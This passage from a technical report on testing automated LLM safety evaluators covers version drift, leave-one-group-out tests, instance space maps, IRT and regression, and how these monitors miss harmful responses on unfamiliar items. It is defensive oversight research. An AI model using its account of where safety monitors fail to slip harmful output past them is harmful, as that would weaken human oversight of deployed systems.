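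Fixed items also help separate a change in the evaluator from a change in the tested model. If the scores of stored responses change by more than they do between repeated runs, the tested model can't be the cause. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a statistical method for this problem. Its experiments simulate a changed evaluator by substituting a smaller model or telling the same model to grade more harshly.

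Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, give a detailed picture of what an update can do. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same proposals for machine-learning research. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific rationale for each. Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

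| What changed | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | The average moves but the order of the items stays the same | Adjust the scores |
| Order | Items trade places more than they do between runs of one version | Rescore the items |
| Resolution | Most items receive the same score | Don't use the new version |

They propose checking for these changes with about 200 evaluator calls before using a new version. The choice of sample matters, because Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on a specially constructed set but by only 0.11 on the ordinary proposals, where the difference could be due to chance. Mistral Small 3.2 still distinguished good from bad when it reviewed code. An update can therefore make an evaluator unusable in one region but not in another, which is a reason to check each trusted region separately.

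For evaluators that only pass or flag, comparing two versions' verdicts on unlabelled items can limit how much worse the new version could be. When the versions disagree about an item whose correct label is not in dispute, exactly one is right, so the new version's error rate can't exceed the old version's by more than the share of verdicts that changed. Suppose the old version's error rate in a region is below 5%, and the new version changes 300 of 10,000 verdicts there. The new error rate is then below 8%, whatever the correct labels are. If experts label the 300 and side with the new version on 200, its error rate across the 10,000 items is one percentage point lower than the old version's. Responses that the old version flagged and the new one passes deserve attention first, since each could be a new missed harm.

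### Leaving out a whole group

Before a new model arrives, a laboratory can rehearse its arrival with one that it already has:

1. Remove every item from one tested model.
2. Rebuild the map from the remaining items, including the scaling, features, axes and trusted regions.
3. Place the removed items on that map, and count how many fall outside the trusted regions.
4. Measure the evaluator's error rate on those that fall inside, with missed harms counted separately.
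5. Repeat this for each tested model, and report the worst result as well as the average.

The same procedure works for prompt sources and harm topics. When a topic is left out, its column contains only zeros and the laboratory has to drop it, so only the other features provide information, as with a new hazard.

Random cross-validation can't replace this test, because it puts items from every group in the training data. Suppose one area of the map contains 100 labelled items from a tested model, E, and 50 from other models. The evaluator is wrong on 40 of E's items and one of the others, an error rate of 27%, so the laboratory doesn't trust the area. In five-fold cross-validation, each training set includes about 80 of E's items, so the laboratory rejects the area every time and the errors there never count against the trusted regions. If the laboratory leaves out E entirely, the area's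 error rate is 2%. The laboratory may then trust the area, and testing on E's items shows an error rate of 40%. The laboratory would have made the same mistake if E had been released after the map was drawn.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much random splits can inflate a classifier's scores. The task was to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. AUROC was 0.996 in random cross-validation but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out for testing. On six datasets with their own test sets, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 percentage points.

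This is partly because the classifier could recognise which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, and many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. For those datasets, knowing the source was enough to label the prompt correctly. But accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts. An ISA map could have the same weakness if a feature such as length mainly identifies the benchmark an item came from.

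The size of the group left out also matters. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tests detectors of unsafe content and of rule violations. Detectors trained only on rule violations had an average AUROC of 0.55 on seven safety datasets. Those trained only on safety data averaged 0.48 on rule violations, and about 0.3 on finance and law, where they tended to rank violations below acceptable texts. On familiar data, AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.98. A laboratory that leaves out one dataset but keeps very similar ones may therefore get an optimistic result. For the same reason, it should leave out related models together, such as all the Gemma models.

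The number of groups limits what this test can show, however many items each group contains. If the map holds for all five models a laboratory has tested, and future models are like random draws from the same population, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that the map would fail for fewer than about 45% of future models. Future models may also differ systematically from past ones, which would make even that figure optimistic.

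### Filling the gaps

ISA can fill an empty area of the map by generating new instances there. Muñoz and Smith-Miles did this in *Generating New Space-Filling Test Instances for Continuous Black-Box Optimization*, for algorithms that search for the lowest value of a function. The 6,480 variants of the standard benchmark's 24 basic functions left much of the map empty. The researchers chose target points and used genetic programming, which repeatedly combined and altered formulas and kept those whose features were closest to the target's. Each target could take up to 400,000 candidate formulas, and generating a function of ten variables took about 12 hours on a 16-core computer.

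Targets on the two-dimensional map were easier to reach than targets defined by all eight features, because many combinations of features lead to the same point. However, using the map gave less control over what kind of function appeared at each target. Some targets may have been impossible to reach. The new functions were generally harder for the three algorithms tested, and 275 of about 1,500 were hard for BFGS but not for the other two.

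Muñoz and Smith-Miles also suggest discarding instances that are easy for every algorithm before repeating the analysis. A safety laboratory could do this when choosing features, but it would have to keep the easy instances when measuring error rates, or the evaluator would look worse than it is.

Safety items are much harder than formulas to place at a chosen point on the map. A formula's features depend only on the formula, but a safety item's position also depends on a response that the laboratory doesn't write. A small change to a prompt can turn a refusal into full compliance and move the item far across the map. Trying 400,000 candidates would mean collecting and tagging 400,000 responses. The laboratory could edit a response to match the target features, but the result might be unlike anything a real model produces, and the edits could change the correct label.

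A more practical way to fill a gap in the map is to write varied prompts for the missing kind of item, collect responses from several models, place them all on the map and keep those that land in the gap. Experts then label only these. If one language model writes all the prompts, the new items may all share one style.

Only people can supply the labels. Muñoz and Smith-Miles didn't know the true minima of their new functions, so for each they used the lowest value that any of the three algorithms found. That is reasonable in optimisation, where anyone can check that one value is lower than another. The equivalent for safety would be to accept the evaluators' majority verdict, but evaluators share too many errors for that to be reliable, especially on unfamiliar items.

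### When to redraw the map

Some changes require only a new footprint, while others make the axes themselves out of date:

| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| Expert reviews trigger the alarm in a trusted region | Suspend the region, look for a missing feature and rebuild the map |
| Many new items fall outside the tested regions | Send them to experts, then rebuild the map with their labels |
| The evaluator's model, prompt or threshold changes | Rescore the labelled items, redraw the footprints and retest the regions |
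| The scoring rule changes | Relabel the affected items and rebuild the map |
| The model that tags the features changes | Retag all the items and rebuild the map |

The laboratory can normally keep the old axes for a new evaluator, provided that the features don't depend on the evaluator. If the evaluator's correct and incorrect scores are mixed across the map, its errors may follow a feature that SIFTED dropped, and the laboratory should repeat the feature selection. New items can also change which features matter, as Muñoz and Smith-Miles warned in their earlier study of footprints.

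The laboratory should decide in advance how many items outside the tested regions count as "many", for example 10% of a new model's responses. Otherwise it may be tempted to keep a convenient map for too long. While it rebuilds the map, it can keep using old regions that none of these events has affected, until the new regions pass their own tests.

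## Does a two-dimensional map beat simpler methods?

Building and maintaining an ISA map takes a lot of work, so a laboratory should ask whether a simpler method would find the evaluator's errors just as well. The map is also at a disadvantage because it reduces every item to two coordinates.

### What the projection loses

Suppose a map uses three features: length, specialist knowledge and number of user turns. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average, and the weights that turn them into coordinates are

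A = [1 0 1; 0 1 1]

so z₁ = f₁ + f₃ and z₂ = f₂ + f₃. An item that is average in every respect has the features (0, 0, 0) and lands at the centre. Another item has a longer response, needs more specialist knowledge and comes from a shorter conversation, by one standard deviation each. Its features are (1, 1, −1), so its coordinates are 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 − 1 = 0, and it also lands at the centre. If the evaluator is right on the first item and wrong on the second, no border on the map can separate them.

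The same thing happens to any two items that differ only along the direction (1, 1, −1). A map with m features has at least m − 2 independent directions like this, so the timetabling map, with seven features, has five.

PILOT's weights are chosen partly to fit performance, so it would probably avoid these weights if one evaluator's errors rose steadily along that direction. But if one evaluator fails on long responses, a second on specialist topics and a third on long conversations, and these features are unrelated, PILOT's two axes can't represent all three trends accurately.

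A laboratory can avoid this loss by using the map only for display. Sun, Esler and colleagues (2020), in *Instance Space Analysis for the Car Sequencing Problem*, studied how to order cars on a production line so that no workstation gets too many demanding cars in a row. They plotted the problems in two dimensions but trained their algorithm selection models on the full set of features. However, a safety laboratory that did the same could no longer draw the border between accepted and reviewed items on the map.

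### Four simpler methods

The simplest alternative to ISA is a table of error rates by harm topic. It would not show that the invented evaluator does badly on stories, because stories can appear under any topic.

A decision tree would do much better if fiction is one of the features. Its first split would separate the direct replies, which have a 1% error rate, from the stories, which have a 50% error rate. A single split on the number of turns could also separate the two items that coincided on the map. However, changing a few labels can change the first split and therefore every rule below it. When errors depend on a sum, such as length plus specialist knowledge, a tree also needs many splits to approximate the diagonal border, whereas an ISA axis can represent the sum directly.

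A classifier trained on all the features, like the reliability models in Jury-on-Demand, avoids the projection and estimates the risk of evaluator error for each item. It doesn't produce regions that people can inspect, and it gives an estimate even for an item unlike anything in its training data. It may also need many labels. A rough rule for logistic regression is at least ten errors for each feature. With nine features and an evaluator that is wrong on 10% of items, that means 90 errors, or about 900 labelled items.

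Calibrated confidence needs no features. When Jung and colleagues required 80% agreement with people, their system could give a verdict on almost 80% of the items in a subset of Chatbot Arena. It could judge fewer items in their test with a stricter 85% target. The method fails when an evaluator is confidently wrong about one kind of response, as with the calmly worded advice in the earlier example. Published results can also leave out the human review that uncertain items would need. Badshah and colleagues, for example, excluded those items from their experiments.

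The table compares the methods. The test sizes are for showing an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence overall, if the test finds no errors:

| Method | What it shows | Labels needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error by topic (12 topics) | An error rate for each topic | 107 per topic, or 1,284 | Misses patterns that cut across topics |
| Decision tree (5 groups) | Rules that people can read | Enough to grow the tree, then 90 per group, or 450 | Rules can change with a few labels |
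| Classifier on all features | A risk for each item | Perhaps 900 to train, then 59 accepted items | No visible regions; the limit holds only on average |
| Calibrated confidence | A threshold for accepting verdicts | At least 59 accepted items; Jung and colleagues used about 500 labels | Hides confident errors; the limit holds only on average |
| ISA (10 regions) | A map of items and errors | Enough to build the map and choose regions, then 104 per region, or 1,040 | Loses information in the projection |

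The final test takes as much work for a map with ten regions as for a table with ten topics, because the work depends on the number of groups, not on how the laboratory found them. However, the laboratory can define the table's groups without labels.

### The UK AI Security Institute's regression framework

Regression can measure several influences on an evaluator's scores at once. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, developed a framework for this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The general equation is

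g(μ) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

where μ is the expected score, each X is a property of the grader or the response, and each β is the size of that property's effect. The function g converts the score to a scale on which the effects add up.

Their main example follows an imaginary researcher, Florence, who grades 100 answers from 1 to 10 and has an automated evaluator grade the same answers. The model places each answer on a continuous hidden scale at

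φ = β₀ + β₁G

where G is +1 for the evaluator and −1 for Florence. Cutpoints divide the hidden scale into the ten grades. In the simulated data, the evaluator graded more strictly than Florence, so β₁ was negative.

Suppose, for example, that β₀ is 0, β₁ is −0.4, and the cutpoint between grades 6 and 7 is at 0. Florence's position on the hidden scale is then +0.4, and her chance of giving a 7 or higher is 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or 60%. The evaluator's position is −0.4, so its chance is 40%. The evaluator's position minus Florence's is 2β₁, or −0.8.

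Florence can add a term for which of two tested models wrote the answer, then use the same analysis to find out which model is better and how strict the evaluator is. Other terms can test whether an evaluator favours longer answers or answers from its own model family. The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that this is useful when data are noisy or scarce.

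The framework can also help explain low agreement between graders. In one simulation, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness from the model's predictions, alpha rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from a consistent difference in strictness. A laboratory could correct such a difference without replacing the evaluator.

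The basic equation compares only graders' average scores, which seriously limits its use for deciding which verdicts to trust. Suppose experts flag 20 of 100 stories as harmful, and the evaluator flags 20 different ones. The estimated grader effect would be about zero, even though the evaluator missed every story the experts flagged. Dubois and colleagues can add a separate effect for each combination of grader and question, but this requires many graded responses to each question (50 in their example).

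A laboratory can fill this gap by using the ISA features to predict whether the evaluator matched the expert. The framework then becomes a classifier on all features, and people can also read the size and uncertainty of each effect.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where researchers use it to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. They use "item" to mean a benchmark prompt, and their equation for the chance that a model passes it is

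P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of passing an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. If the discrimination is 0.5, the chance is 62%.

The study found that no single ability could summarise safety. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities across the eight benchmarks, while three factors, named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench usually did well on SORRY-Bench too (a correlation of 0.89), but tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A model's high and low scores would therefore partly cancel out in an average of these three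 benchmarks.

IRT can also shorten testing. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, score estimates from about ten items, chosen one at a time according to the model's earlier results, had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random items. The advantage shrank as tests grew longer, and with 50 items, random selection was at least as good on five of the eight benchmarks. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues report savings of at least 80% on benchmarks where a shorter test can closely reproduce the full ranking.

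None of this measures whether the evaluator is right. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored each response with its benchmark's prescribed method, which ranged from string matching to a language model, and IRT assumes those scores are correct. Suppose a tested model responds safely to a prompt 20% of the time, and the evaluator wrongly passes 30% of harmful responses but never flags a safe one. The recorded pass rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%, so the prompt looks much easier than it is.

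A more complex version of IRT adds a minimum pass rate, c, for each item:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a minimum of c = 0.3 and an underlying pass rate of 20%, this also gives 44%. The minimum was designed to represent lucky guesses in exams, but it has the same effect as a lenient evaluator. Including it improved the model's fit only for HarmBench, by one standard measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that lenient scoring of some items may be the reason, but expert labels would be needed to confirm this.

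Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, studied HarmBench alone, using the scores that two language models gave to 81 tested models' responses. They compared versions of IRT by their log-loss on held-out scores, where lower is better. Log-loss was 0.470 with one ability, 0.322 with one ability and a minimum pass rate, and 0.258 with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and copyright requests. HarmBench therefore seems to measure several things. However, part of what looks like a separate copyright ability could come from the evaluators, since Zhang found that verdicts on HarmBench's copyright prompts were unusually sensitive to the evaluator's instructions.

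Researchers can apply IRT to evaluators directly. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) first tests whether an evaluator's ratings stay consistent when its prompt contains typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. If they do, it compares the overall distribution of the evaluator's quality estimates with the distribution of people's estimates. This comparison would not detect an evaluator that swapped its ratings of a safe and a harmful response, because the distribution would stay the same.

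*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) estimates the reliability of individual verdicts from a group of evaluators. Its hidden variable is the group's consensus, which the paper distinguishes from the correct answer. If all the evaluators share a weakness, the consensus will reflect it.

### Footprints without a shared map

Nikolikj, Doerr and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Instance Footprint*, find an algorithm's strengths without ISA's projection. Muñoz, who helped to develop ISA, is one of the authors. Their method has four steps:

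1. Train a regression model to predict one algorithm's performance from all the chosen features.
2. Calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction, using a technique called SHAP.
3. Sort the problems into four groups, according to whether the algorithm did well and whether the prediction was accurate.
4. Compare the important features of the problems that were predictably easy with those of the problems that were predictably hard.

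The third step is a useful safeguard because it separates the cases the features explain from those they don't. Nikolikj and colleagues tested the method on an optimisation algorithm and 24 types of mathematical function, with five versions of each. Three types were predictably easy in all five rounds of testing, and six were predictably hard. The algorithm solved five other types every time, but the regression model never predicted its results on them accurately enough. For a safety evaluator, this last group would be responses it scores correctly for reasons the laboratory can't yet explain.

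The results depend heavily on the regression model. In one round, the algorithm solved 12 functions. A random forest predicted its performance accurately on four of them, a nearest-neighbour model on eight and a support vector machine on two. All three models were accurate on only one function.

Nikolikj and colleagues compare their method with ISA in principle, but leave a comparison of the two methods' results to future research. ISA puts all the algorithms on one plane, while their method gives each algorithm its own space. They therefore warn against using their method's footprints to compare algorithms. They also point out that interpreting an ISA map relies on the researcher's judgement, with no standard procedure for the final analysis.

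Smith-Miles also helped develop a method that needs no features, described in *Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory* (Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles, 2023). It reverses the usual roles in IRT, so that each algorithm acts as an exam question and each problem as a student. The method calculates each problem's difficulty from the algorithms' results, arranges the problems along a single line by difficulty, and finds the part of the line where each algorithm does best. This avoids the work of producing features and the somewhat arbitrary choice between them. But like other measures based on evaluators' past results, it can't place a new item on the line until an expert labels that item.

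### When difficulty depends on the label

*PyHard*, which applies ISA to a single dataset, has the same problem with some of its features. Its case study used records of 5,156 people with COVID-19, half of whom needed hospital treatment. Seven classifiers predicted who would be hospitalised, and 13 measures described how hard each record was to classify.

The map showed three clusters of difficult records. When the researchers read the originals, they found that one cluster included people wrongly recorded as not hospitalised and others who had sought hospital care too late. Another cluster contained hospitalised people with few, mild symptoms recorded, possibly because their forms were incomplete. A safety laboratory could use such a map to look for mistakes in its expert labels.

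The laboratory could not use all 13 measures to place new items. One of them, k-disagreeing neighbours, is the share of a record's most similar records that have a different label from it. Suppose that, of the ten labelled responses most similar to a new one, seven are acceptable and three are harmful. The new response scores 0.3 if it is acceptable and 0.7 if it is harmful. The laboratory is trying to find out which it is, so it cannot calculate the score. It could instead use the share of the ten neighbours that the evaluator scored wrongly, because this requires no label for the new response.

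### What the map adds

ISA has three advantages that may not show up in a comparison of error rates. First, it makes gaps in the labelled data easy to see. A table of 12 topics, ten languages and three length ranges has 360 cells, so 1,000 labels would average fewer than three per cell. A single map shows where labelled items are sparse and, judging by the features, how far the map could extend. The map doesn't show every gap, because an unusual item can land among ordinary ones.

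ISA also shows the performance of many evaluators on one plane, whereas separate decision trees for ten evaluators would usually divide the items in ten different ways. A laboratory can then see where one evaluator does well and another fails, and consider using each in a different region. A topic table also allows this comparison, but only topic by topic.

Finally, people can check ISA's explanations. If a region appears to contain long medical answers on which an evaluator fails, someone can read the items there to see whether that description fits. Smith-Miles and Muñoz acknowledge that the features may not explain the results in every region, but the map at least shows where to look for a missing feature. A decision tree's rules are just as easy to check, so ISA has this advantage mainly over classifiers that combine many features.

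### An experiment with equal label budgets

A direct comparison would show whether these advantages are worth the information that the projection loses. It could work as follows:

1. Collect responses from several families of tested models, using both ordinary and adversarial prompts, and score them all with the same evaluator.
2. Set aside every response from one model family, and every response to one prompting method.
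3. Give each method the same 1,000 randomly chosen expert labels from the remaining responses. This budget has to cover everything, including feature selection and the choice of thresholds.
4. Have each method select the 20% of the evaluator's passes on the set-aside responses that it considers riskiest. Experts review these.
5. Measure the share of harmful set-aside responses that neither the evaluator nor the review catches.

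To measure this outcome, experts would have to label all the set-aside responses without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. The experiment would compare ISA, error by topic, a decision tree, a classifier on all features and calibrated confidence, with a random 20% as a baseline. All methods that use features should choose from the same set. Repeating the experiment with 300 and 3,000 labels would show whether the best method depends on how many labels are available.

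The experiment should also include a second version of ISA's own classifier, trained on the features that SIFTED selected instead of on the two coordinates. The difference between the two versions would measure how much the projection worsens the classifier's predictions, separately from the effect of feature selection.

The set-aside responses need to include enough harmful ones to show a difference between ISA and a simpler method. Suppose that 7% of all harmful responses are caught only by ISA and 2% only by the simpler method. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, after correcting for four comparisons with ISA, the laboratory needs about 400 harmful responses. At the 3.66% rate of harm that Mishra and colleagues found, that means labelling about 11,000 responses, and more if many share a prompt. Adversarial prompts that produce harmful responses more often would reduce this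 number.

If the topic table misses no more harm than ISA, the laboratory should use the simpler table to decide which items to review. If the classifier does better with all the selected features than with two coordinates, the laboratory can use the features for decisions and keep the map for finding gaps. The two-coordinate classifier could also do better on unfamiliar models, because with only two inputs it has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

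A second experiment could compare the explanations by giving one group of analysts the ISA map and another the decision tree. Each group would choose 100 new passes for experts to label, and the better explanation would be the one whose group chose more passes that turned out to be missed harms.
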